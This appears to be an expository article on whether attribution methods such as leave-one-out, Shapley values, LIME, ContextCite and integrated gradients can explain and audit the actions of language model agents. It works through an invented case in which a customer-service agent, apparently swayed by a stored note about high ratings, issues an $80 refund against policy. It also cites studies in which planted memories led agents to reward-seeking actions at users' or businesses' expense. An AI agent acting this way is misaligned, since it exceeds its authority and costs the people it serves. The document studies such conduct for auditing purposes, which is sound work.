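# Can post-hoc attribution methods audit the decisions of language model agents?

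## What would an auditor need to know about an agent's action?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes a continuation by computing which words are likely to come next. A language model agent uses such a model to carry out a task over several steps. The model calls tools, such as a database search or a payment service, reads the results, and uses them to choose its next step. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and deal with customers. Feature attribution is one family of methods that might explain why an agent did something unexpected. It scores each part of a model's input by how much that part influenced the output. Researchers developed most of these methods for models that make one prediction from one input, whereas an agent's action may come at the end of a long chain of steps. Whether the scores could satisfy an auditor or a court depends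 first on what an auditor has to find out.

### How a run unfolds

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines an agent as a system that runs in a loop, makes one decision after another, and determines for itself how to reach its goal. A chatbot, by contrast, answers requests in a conversation. An agent's language model is surrounded by a scaffold, ordinary software that assembles the text the model reads, carries out the tool calls it writes, and feeds the results back in. The acting model is the language model that took the action under audit.

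Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, give this a compact notation. At step *t* the model receives the history so far,

H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t),

and produces the next action, a_t. Each *o* is an observation, meaning something that reached the model from outside: the opening instructions, a tool result, a retrieved memory. Each *a* is something the model produced, and a passage of reasoning counts as much as a tool call. The whole ordered sequence is the trajectory, and one unit of it, such as a single user message or tool result, is a component. Memories need a word of explanation. Many agents keep notes from earlier runs, and the scaffold copies the notes that look relevant into the text for the current one.

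In this notation, every action joins the history and so becomes part of the input to all later actions. An agent that searches for the wrong order number will read the wrong record and then reason sensibly from it. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the older setting, in which a model computes y = f(x) and the only question is which features of x produced y. For an agent, the question is why it took this action at this point, given what it had read and what else it could have done.

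### A refund nobody requested

The following case is invented. An online shop lets an agent handle its customers' messages, and a customer writes to ask about a late order. The trajectory runs like this:

| Component | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The shop's refund policy: a late order qualifies if the customer asks for a refund and the parcel is at least ten days overdue. A supervisor can approve exceptions. |
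| User message | A question about where the order is, with no mention of a refund |
| Memory | A stored note that past refunds earned high ratings from customers |
| Tool call | A lookup of the order |
| Tool result | Parcel in transit, six days overdue |
| Reasoning | A short passage: the order is late, the customer is unhappy, a refund would put things right |
| Tool call | A refund of $80 |

The customer is delighted and leaves five stars. No tool returned an error, and nothing in the run looks like a failure.

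Amazon's cloud business has added refund processing to its customer-service agents, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Experiments also show that a stored note of this sort can steer a model. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case gave seven models a set of past actions, the feedback those actions had earned, and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, chose the kind of action that had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without access to a memory that mixed sound and misleading entries, and found the agents without it markedly safer. Both teams planted the memories themselves, so their percentages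 don't measure how often this happens in real shops.

Qian and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the experiments with the 40 cases, use a very similar refund as an example to motivate their attribution method. It is not among the eight trajectories on which they tested the method.

### What happened, what influenced it, and whether the rules allowed it

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that has emailed out information it should have kept private, and asks what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Attribution methods address a different question, which is what influenced the action. An auditor reviewing the refund would want to know what happened, what influenced it, whether the rules allowed it, and who answers for it. These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one settles less about the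 others than one might expect.

A log can show that the agent looked up the order, issued $80, and wrote to the customer, but it may lack important details. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data that came back. An auditor with such a log would know that the agent had checked the order, but not whether the shop's system had reported the parcel as late or as lost. Even a complete record would show only that the policy, the customer's message, the lookup and the note were in the model's context when it issued the refund. It would not show which of them mattered, because a component can be in the context without affecting the decision.

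Influence concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the agent would have issued the refund without the note. Attribution methods quantify this using formulas that differ considerably. Suppose that without the note, the agent would have given only a delivery date. The auditor then knows that the note caused the refund, but not whether the refund was allowed. It broke the policy because the customer had not asked for a refund and the parcel was six days overdue rather than ten. It would have broken the policy just as badly if the delay had prompted the refund and the note had had no influence. If the shop had authorised its agent to make goodwill refunds of up to $100, a refund that depended entirely on the note would have been within the rules, although the shop might still want to remove the note.

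An auditor also can't reach a verdict from the policy alone. The invented policy lets a supervisor approve exceptions. If the shop's system has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the record whether this refund was a breach or an approved exception. Nian and colleagues classify a rule checked against a record as complied with, violated, or undecidable. They point out that one missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the system logs.

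An auditor also needs to know who is accountable for the action. Much of the literature uses a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, whom *No One to Blame* (2026) quotes. Under this definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. The agent fits the role of actor poorly because, as *Follow the Norm* (2026) points out, an AI system is not a person with moral standing, however readily users treat it as one. The people behind the agent are numerous enough that each can blame another. For the refund, they include the shop, the firm that sold it the agent, the developer of the acting model, and whoever decided that the memory should store customers' ratings without the circumstances that led to them. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain that runs from the user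 through the agent and its tools to an outside service. That chain fits this case awkwardly, because the user did not ask for a refund.

For Nian and colleagues, an audit verdict consists of the action, its context, a finding on compliance, the responsible party or chain, and a guarantee that nobody has tampered with the evidence. They do not include which inputs influenced the model. If they are right, an auditor could find for or against the shop without any attribution scores. Qian and colleagues would reply that a search for errors finds nothing in a case like this one, and that the shop needs to know why the agent acted before it can judge whether the decision was made on proper grounds.

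Asking about influence also has a practical use, because the shop can't tell from a finding of breach what to repair. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into system factors (training, design and the scaffold), contextual factors (what the agent met in this run) and cognitive errors (visible flaws in how it handled a task, with no implication that it has a human-like mind). The refund may involve all three. The design of the memory is a system factor, the note itself is a contextual factor, and treating a question as a demand for compensation is a cognitive error. Scores for the components of a trajectory can point to the note, but not to the model's training or the design decision that let the note exist, because neither is a component of the trajectory.

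### The evidence on offer

An auditor of the refund would have the audit record, attribution scores, and the agent's own account. The audit record is the stored evidence from which an outsider can reconstruct the run. At best, it shows what the agent read and did, in what order, and supplies the facts to which the auditor applies the policy. Attribution scores can at best show which components made the refund more or less likely. The agent's own account is what it wrote about its reasons, either in its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before an answer or action) or in reply to a later question. At best, this account gives the auditor a readable hypothesis to check.

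*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) revisits an old observation that "account" can mean a detailed record kept to a set standard, as in bookkeeping, or a story that makes conduct look legitimate. The audit record is the first kind of account, but the agent's reasoning passage may be only the second. The two are easy to confuse because the passage is also part of the record. The record shows that the model wrote, before the refund, that the order was late and the customer unhappy, but it doesn't show whether those considerations produced the refund. Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning is not always faithful to the process behind an action, and Chaduvula and colleagues add that the two can differ especially when memories or tool results dominate the decision, as they did for the refund.

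Attribution scores are a kind of post-hoc explanation, because a separate procedure computes them after the model has produced its output. Other kinds need no access to the model. For example, *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes generating both structured and plain-language explanations of an agent's decisions from only the log of its run. A chain of thought is not post-hoc in this sense, since the model writes it before acting and may draw on it when it acts.

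Any such explanation can be judged separately on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model actually depended on, and its plausibility, the degree to which it convinces people. Suppose the shop explains the refund by the six-day delay, which most people would accept at once. An engineer then finds that the agent still refunds the money when the delay is deleted from the lookup result, but not when the note is deleted. The shop's explanation was therefore plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would have cited the note about high ratings, although that sounds like a worse reason for a refund.

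Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argued for defining and testing faithfulness separately from whether people find an explanation convincing. It also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. A single counterexample is enough to show that a method is sometimes unfaithful, and almost every method has one, so it is more useful to measure how faithful a method is and how often. Faithfulness is also different from soundness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a definition that distinguishes an accurate description of a model's decision process from a good argument for the right answer. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the refund would not justify paying it.

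Plausibility matters to an audit because someone may have a reason to want a plausible explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is better seen as an aim of the explainer than as a property of the explanation, since people explain to persuade, justify themselves and assign blame as well as to inform. A shop under investigation would benefit from an explanation that cites the delay rather than the note.

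### Who is asking

How much this matters depends on who receives the explanation. A developer debugging the agent wants the whole trajectory, including its errors and the state of every tool. Developers can also tolerate a rough method, because they can test its suggestion by removing the note and rerunning the agent, and they lose only an afternoon if the suggestion is wrong.

According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an auditor who checks compliance needs to know the origin of the evidence, the version of the policy in force, the permissions the agent held and the decisions on file. A developer could often do without most of these. The auditor also cannot simply take the company's word for the result, so a rough method is harder to accept.

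Suppose the shop notices its mistake and takes the $80 back. The affected customer needs the main reason for the decision, the name of whoever is responsible, and a way to object. A list of scores wouldn't help, and the trajectory probably wouldn't either. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) observes that the step-by-step display in ChatGPT's agent mode already has more steps than users can review, and may make them less inclined to try. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) reasonably sets a slightly higher standard, that an explanation must contain enough for its recipient to check and dispute it. A short, friendly summary can fail that standard more easily than a long log, because it may leave out the fact an objection would depend on. *When Agents Act Unwatched* therefore recommends a separate view for each audience, with every view tied to the same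 record of the action.

A court is a forum in Bovens's full sense, with the power to impose consequences, and the duties it enforces vary by jurisdiction. It also lets each side challenge the other's evidence. If the customer sued over the $80 and the shop defended itself with attribution scores, the customer's lawyer could ask who computed them, on which model, and whether another method would have picked out a different component.

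## How do attribution methods decide what influenced an output?

Two attribution methods can score the same refund differently without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Most methods remove part of the input and measure how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 existing methods work this way and that three choices define each one: how it removes part of the input, which model behaviour it measures, and how it turns the measurements into a score for each part. The choices are independent, and recombining them produced more than 60 new methods. The paper identifies the reasoning behind removal with John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century method of difference, which compares a case where an effect occurs with an otherwise identical case that lacks one circumstance.

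### The probability of an action

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many such numbers get very small, so researchers usually add logarithms instead:

log p(a | H) = log p(y_1 | H) + log p(y_2 | H, y_1) + … + log p(y_m | H, y_1, …, y_{m−1})

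Here H is the history the model has read and y_1 to y_m are the tokens of the action a. To score an altered history, an auditor gives the model that history followed by the original action and reads off the probabilities of the action's tokens. The model doesn't generate any new text, so this takes only one forward pass, a single run of the model's computation from input to output.

The result is the probability of one exact text, which can be far lower than the chance of a refund in some form. If a tool call has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole call is only 0.12. A component that affects only the wording of the call can therefore get a high score. One remedy is to score part of the text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this by taking the probability of a chosen passage given everything before it, including the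 earlier part of the response. An auditor of the refund could score the choice of the refund tool separately from the amount of $80, and may well find different influences on each. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cancelled a flight. The policy and the user's confirmation explain why it called the cancellation tool, while the reservation number came from the user's original request.

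Some providers return text without probabilities. An auditor would then have to run the model repeatedly and count refunds, and small differences take many runs to detect. For example, the auditor would need about 220 runs of each version for the gap between a 5% and a 10% chance of a refund to be twice its standard error.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one component, leaves everything else in place, and records how far the action's probability falls:

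score of i = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without i)

The refund case illustrates this with plain probabilities instead of logarithms. The two components are the stored note about high ratings and the delay notice, which is the part of the lookup result showing that the parcel is six days overdue. The policy, the customer's message and the rest of the lookup stay fixed. The example also assumes that the model decides straight after the lookup, without writing a reasoning passage. The probabilities below are invented.

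| Components present | Chance of a refund, case one | Chance of a refund, case two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Note only | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Delay notice only | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In case one, a refund is likely only when both components are present. Removing either lowers the chance from 0.90 to 0.10, so each scores 0.80. The two scores add up to 1.60, although the components together raised the chance by only 0.85. In case two, either component is enough, so removing just one changes nothing and each scores 0.

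The zeros correctly predict that if the shop deleted the note and the same customer wrote again, the agent would still pay. They don't show that the note is harmless. In case two, the note raises the chance of a refund from 0.05 to 0.90 for a customer whose parcel isn't late, and a shop that relied on leave-one-out would keep the note.

This example leaves out the model's reasoning for simplicity, but in a real run that reasoning would stay in the history after the auditor removed the note. If the note had prompted the model to write that a refund would put things right, that sentence would still make a refund more likely, and the note's score would understate its effect.

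### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. For a language model, the players are components and the payoff is the probability of the action, or its logarithm. A component's Shapley value is how much it adds to the payoff when components are added one at a time, starting from none, averaged over all possible orders.

Two components can be added in two orders. In case one, the note raises the chance by 0.05 if it comes first (from 0.05 to 0.10) and by 0.80 if it comes second (from 0.10 to 0.90), which averages to 0.425. In case two, it raises the chance by 0.85 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, which also averages to 0.425. The delay notice gets the same score in both cases.

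For n components the general formula is

φ_i = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of components that leaves out i. v(S) is the payoff when only the components in S are present, and |S| is the number of components in S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

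Shapley values can't distinguish the two cases because of how they handle joint effects. The joint effect of two components is what remains after subtracting their separate effects:

joint effect = v(both) − v(note only) − v(delay notice only) + v(neither)

The joint effect is +0.75 in case one and −0.85 in case two. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) interprets a positive value as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. The Shapley value divides any joint effect equally among its members, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) shows this equal division for both synergy and redundancy. The note therefore receives 0.425 in both cases. In case one, this is its separate effect of 0.05 plus half of 0.75, and in case two, it is 0.85 minus half of 0.85.

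An auditor who sees only the Shapley values therefore can't tell whether both components were needed or either was enough. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases because it measures what would happen if one component were removed from this run. Shapley values measure each component's share of the total rise, averaged over many hypothetical runs. Because the two methods measure different things, an expert who reports "the influence of the note" without naming the method hasn't specified what was measured.

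*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) solves the problem for pairs by reporting joint effects separately. Applied to the refund, the index gives 0.05 for each component and 0.75 for the pair in case one, and 0.85 for each component and −0.85 for the pair in case two. The scores still add up to 0.85 in both cases. The report is longer, since 40 components form 780 pairs, and the scores for pairs still include effects that need three or more components.

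### What the Shapley axioms guarantee

Shapley values are popular largely because of a uniqueness proof. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that no other way of dividing the payoff satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the payoff with all components present minus the payoff with none. In both refund cases this is 0.85.
- **Symmetry:** two components that make the same difference to every set of other components get the same score.
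- **Null player:** a component that never changes the payoff, whichever others are present, gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if the payoff is the sum of two separate payoffs, each component's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this result to machine learning under the name SHAP. It covers explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, as six existing methods did. Among these explanations, only Shapley values satisfy three closely related conditions.

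The axioms constrain how a method divides the payoffs, but they don't ensure that the payoffs represent the model's decision well. Someone first has to decide what counts as a component, what to put in place of an absent one, and whether to score probabilities or their logarithms, and the proof holds whatever they choose. Efficiency in particular can make an explanation look more complete than it is. The two scores of 0.425 account for the whole rise of 0.85, but they omit the policy, the customer's message and the model's training, all of which stayed fixed.

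The converse of the null-player axiom is also false, because an input can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the output. Suppose a note raised the chance of a refund by 0.40 on its own but lowered it by 0.40 when the delay notice was present. Its Shapley value would be zero, although removing it would change the chance of a refund by 0.40 in either case.

These guarantees require exact Shapley values, which are rarely practical to compute. Every set of components needs its own evaluation, so n components need 2^n evaluations. The refund trajectory has six components before the refund itself, so it needs 64. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 components, which need roughly a million evaluations. Beyond that, analysts sample, either by averaging over random orders or by using Kernel SHAP, a method of Lundberg and Lee that recovers the Shapley values by fitting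 a weighted linear regression to the payoffs of different sets. The regression's weights favour very small and very large sets, where a single component's effect is easiest to see (*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, 2026).

Some shortcuts violate the axioms. *llmSHAP* (2025) proves that one of them, which moves a window along the text, violates both efficiency and symmetry. It also notes that a model that samples its output can respond differently to the same components each time, so the payoff is not a fixed number. Storing and reusing each output restores the axioms, but only for the stored outputs.

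### Fitting a simpler model

A third family replaces the language model with a simple formula that behaves similarly near the input in question. In LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the analyst creates many versions of the input with random parts missing, runs the model on each, and fits a formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g)

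In this expression, f(z) is the model's output on version z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the formula short, for example by allowing only a few words to have non-zero coefficients. If g is linear, its coefficients serve as the attribution scores. The analyst needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 versions to explain one prediction of a large collection of decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

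If all four versions of the refund run count equally, LIME gives each component a coefficient of 0.425 in both cases, the same as its Shapley value. If the weights fall off steeply with distance, the version that lacks both components hardly counts, and the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores of 0.80 in case one and 0 in case two. The analyst chooses how steeply the weights fall off, so LIME can give almost any answer between the Shapley values and the leave-one-out scores.

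The equally weighted line also fits badly. In case one, it predicts a refund probability of −0.14 with neither component and 0.71 with both, when the true figure for both is 0.90. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too nonlinear, even close to the input, for any linear explanation to be faithful. They suggest measuring and reporting the fit's error. An auditor should want that number because the coefficients alone don't show that the line has predicted a negative probability.

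ContextCite adapts this approach to text given to a language model. It divides the text into sources, usually sentences, deletes random subsets of them, and computes the probability of the original response each time. It then fits a linear formula to the logit of that probability, log(p / (1 − p)). The logit can take any value, so the formula never predicts an impossible probability, but the scores become harder to interpret. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that the coefficients then describe changes in the logit, which are more remote from the model's decision than changes in probability. An increase of 2.2 in the logit raises a probability of 10% to 50%, but raises one of 90% only to about 99%.

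ContextCite needs few altered versions of a text because it assumes that few sources matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit the formula with lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. In one of their examples, ContextCite needed 32 altered versions of a 98-sentence text, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. They tested it on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples each from two question-answering datasets and one news-summary dataset. One measure was the drop in the response's log-probability when they deleted the highest-scoring sentences. With 32 versions per text, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention and a measure of semantic similarity.

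Redundancy remains a weakness of ContextCite. Before lasso shrinkage, its formula, fitted to all four versions of the refund run, gives each component a score of 2.57 on the logit scale in both case one and case two. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the method as sensitive to redundancy and indirect dependence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a model to write something, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports what it wrote. The distinction matters for an audit. If the agent had refunded the customer because of the ratings and then cited the delay, a corroborative method would point to the delay notice. All the methods in this section are designed for contributive attribution.

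### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods estimate each token's influence without removing anything from the input. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient is the rate at which the output would change if each number changed very slightly. One backward pass, which runs the computation in reverse from output to input, gives the gradients for all tokens at once. To score a sentence, Cohen-Wang and colleagues added up the absolute values of its tokens' gradients. The calculation requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so an outsider can't apply it to a closed model.

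A gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes from the actual input values, so it can miss an input's influence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. In case two of the refund, the chance has levelled off at 0.90, so a small change to either component may likewise have no effect.

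Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, which represents the absence of any signal, to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness and corresponds to efficiency. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, and the paper recommends checking that the scores add up to this difference.

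Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still disagree. Suppose the function is min(x_1, x_2), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x_1, because it is the smaller number along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective. In the refund case, if the model treated the two components as interchangeable, integrated gradients on the probability scale would also give 0.425 each in both cases, since the scores have to be equal and add up to 0.85.

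### What counts as absent

Every method so far except the plain gradient needs a way to represent a missing component. For images, this is often a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no actual words. ContextCite deletes the text, although the paper mentions a placeholder as an alternative.

The choice of baseline can completely change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x_1 × x_2 at the input (1, 1). Against a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign ½ to each variable. Against (1, 0), they assign 0 to x_1 and 1 to x_2, because only x_2 differs from the baseline. Both results are correct for their respective baselines. Similarly, in the refund example, if the auditor compares case one with a run in which the note is already present, the chance rises from 0.10 to 0.90, and the delay notice gets all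 0.80 of the credit.

The auditor must also decide what counts as the absence of a delay, and the choice isn't obvious. They could delete the words "six days overdue", replace them with "on time", or delete the whole lookup result. Deleting the whole result leaves a tool call with no reply, which may be rare in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such unfamiliar combinations produce misleading scores.

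Another approach averages over values that the missing part might have had, but researchers disagree about how to choose them. The marginal, or interventional, option draws replacements without regard to the rest of the input, such as delays from the shop's orders in general. The conditional option draws only values that fit the rest of the input. Customers who ask where their parcel is tend to have late parcels, so most of the conditional replacements would also be late. Removing the delay notice would then change little, and the customer's question would get some of the notice's credit. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally but often assume independent features to make the calculation feasible, which turns it into the marginal version. Covert and colleagues favour the conditional option because only it agrees with the standard rules of probability. Critics cited by Sarpong and Commey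 object that the conditional option confuses association with causation, while defenders reply that the marginal option tests the model on inputs that would never occur.

For an audit, the critics seem to have the better case. Under the conditional option, a component that the model doesn't use can receive credit because it predicts one that the model does use. This doesn't violate the null-player axiom, which applies to the payoffs, not the model. But an auditor who wants to know what the agent would have done without the note needs to remove the note and keep everything else unchanged.

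### Attention weights

Language models contain many units called attention heads. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that add up to one. These weights seem to show what the model used. To score a component, an analyst can add up the weights on its tokens and average over all heads and layers, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did for comparison. Attention rollout, a refinement, combines the weights layer by layer to trace paths from the input to the output. Neither method removes anything or needs a baseline, and both get all their weights from one forward pass.

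An attention weight only partly determines what an attention head passes on. Pramanik and colleagues cite work showing that a large weight on a vector of small numbers contributes little. Information also reaches the output through connections that skip attention and through layers that process each token separately. Changing the weights sometimes barely changes the prediction. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, attention performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Attention scores can't be calculated from the refund table, because two models with the same four chances could distribute their attention quite differently.

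### Access and cost

| Method | What changes | What stands for "absent" | Access needed | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One component at a time | Deleted or substitute text | Probability of a given text | One forward pass per component, plus one |
| Shapley values | Every set of components | Deleted, substitute or averaged text | Same | 2^n forward passes, fewer with sampling |
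| LIME, ContextCite | Random sets of components | Deleted or substitute text | Same | Set by the analyst, from 32 passes to thousands |
| Gradient | Tiny changes at the actual input | Nothing | Model weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | All embeddings together, along a line | Zero embeddings | Model weights | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Attention | Nothing | Nothing | Attention weights | One forward pass |

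Liu and colleagues measured how much computation and time attribution methods need on records of agents at work. With a small open model, leave-one-out took about 41 forward passes and 9.6 seconds for each question about an action, and ContextCite took 64 passes and 9.9 seconds. Their own gradient-based method took two forward passes, one backward pass, and 2.1 seconds.

Many of the actions studied came from GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI has not released, so the scores were computed on a proxy, a separate model that stands in for the acting model. With a proxy, an auditor can compute gradients for any agent whose trajectory they can read. But the scores measure how sensitive the proxy is to each component, so they are evidence about the acting model only to the extent that the two models depend on the same components.

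## Do attribution scores describe what the model really does?

Even an auditor who can inspect the acting model directly, instead of using a proxy, may get unfaithful scores. Researchers have no record of a model's true reasons to check the scores against, so they test the scores indirectly. Most tests change the input and check whether the model responds as the scores predict. *EvalAttAI* (2023) found no consensus on the best test, and *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reported much the same problem.

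### Removing and restoring text

To draw a deletion curve, an analyst removes components one at a time, starting with the highest score, and plots the probability of the original output after each removal. A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly. An insertion curve starts with everything removed and restores components in the same order, so a good ranking makes it rise quickly. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies both to generated text. It uses the average probability per token, so that length alone doesn't lower an output's score, and it doesn't let a deletion curve rise or an insertion curve fall. This second adjustment hides any component whose removal makes the output more likely. An auditor of the refund would want to see such components, because removing a policy that discouraged the refund would have this effect.

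Two related tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each give a single number instead of a curve. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's prediction changes when the analyst removes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important, and sufficiency measures how well the model keeps its prediction when only those parts remain (*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, 2023).

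Suppose an explanation of the refund lists only the stored note. In case one, the agent is likely to pay only if it has read both the note and the delay notice. Removing the note lowers the chance of a refund from 0.90 to 0.10, so the explanation scores very well on comprehensiveness. It fails on sufficiency because the note without the delay notice gives a chance of only 0.10. In case two, where either component is enough, the explanation fails on comprehensiveness and scores perfectly on sufficiency. The explanation lists one of two equally important components in both cases, and its scores differ only because the models differ.

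A more demanding test is whether scores predict the effects of interventions in general. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the linear datamodeling score, which adds up the scores of a set of sources to predict the effect of removing that set. It is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects over many sets. In case one, the Shapley values of 0.425 for each component put the four versions of the refund run in the right order, so the correlation is 1. But rank correlation measures only whether the order is right, and the predicted probabilities can still be far off. Adding 0.425 to the starting probability of 0.05 predicts a refund probability of 0.475 with the note alone, when the true figure is 0.10.

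*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) sets a stricter standard with two conditions. The predicted change must match the observed change to within a stated tolerance (agreement), and the altered inputs must be of a kind the model was trained on (validity).

### Unnatural inputs and shared assumptions

Deletion tests are often invalid because the model may react to the broken text as well as to the lost information, for example when a tool call has no result or a sentence is missing half its words. *AttributionLab* (2023) studied this problem with image networks designed so that the correct attributions were known. It ranked attribution methods by a deletion-style test and by how well they matched the known attributions. The two rankings agreed much less when the test replaced pixels with values that were absent from the network's training data. *A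 Meaningful Perturbation Metric*, also on images, found that existing tests often distinguished poorly between real attributions and random ones. Some researchers retrain the model on the altered inputs to make them familiar, but *EvalAttAI* points out that the test then evaluates the explanation against a different model.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests are unreliable for large language models in particular. A model may ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training, or it may refuse to answer when the text looks odd. Only the second problem seems serious for an audit. If the agent would have paid whatever the lookup returned, deleting the lookup result has no effect, and a score of zero is correct. If the agent stops paying because the remaining text confuses it, the drop is weak evidence of why it originally paid.

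A test can also favour a method that shares its assumptions. When the test is the drop in probability after deleting the top-ranked component, leave-one-out scores best by definition, because it ranks components by that drop. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports a subtler case. Methods that match words between input and output did better when the test measured text similarity, because both reward overlapping words. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) acknowledges that every way of altering inputs biases the evaluation, and reasonably presents its results as valid for one protocol only. Passing a deletion test shows that a method can predict the effects of deletions, which may be all an auditor wants to know.

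The way a test is calculated can bias its results. Soft sufficiency is a variant of the sufficiency test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, then measures how well the model's predictions are preserved. Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that methods with higher average scores get better marks because they keep more words. They ran the test on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Random scores kept about 80 words per review and came second of eight, with a mark of 0.132. Established gradient methods kept about 20 words and reached at most 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method beat random scores, with a mark of 0.138, and it kept 62 words. Their corrected test makes every method keep the same expected number of words.

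Madsen and colleagues prefer to change the model itself. Their company, Guide Labs, trained a language model called Steerling-8B on text with some of the tokens masked, so inputs with missing tokens resemble its training data. Masking one token is therefore a fair test of its effect, although the separate effects of several tokens may not add up to their combined effect. They report average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This training has to happen before deployment, so it doesn't help an auditor whose acting model had ordinary training.

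### Randomised models, attention and disagreement

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that changes the model rather than the input. If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the attribution maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. Plain gradients changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that produces crisp outlines of objects, gave nearly the same picture after the upper layers had been randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

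The check can show that a method is unfaithful, but passing it doesn't show that the method is faithful. A program that generated a new random map for each model would pass, because its maps would change whenever the model did.

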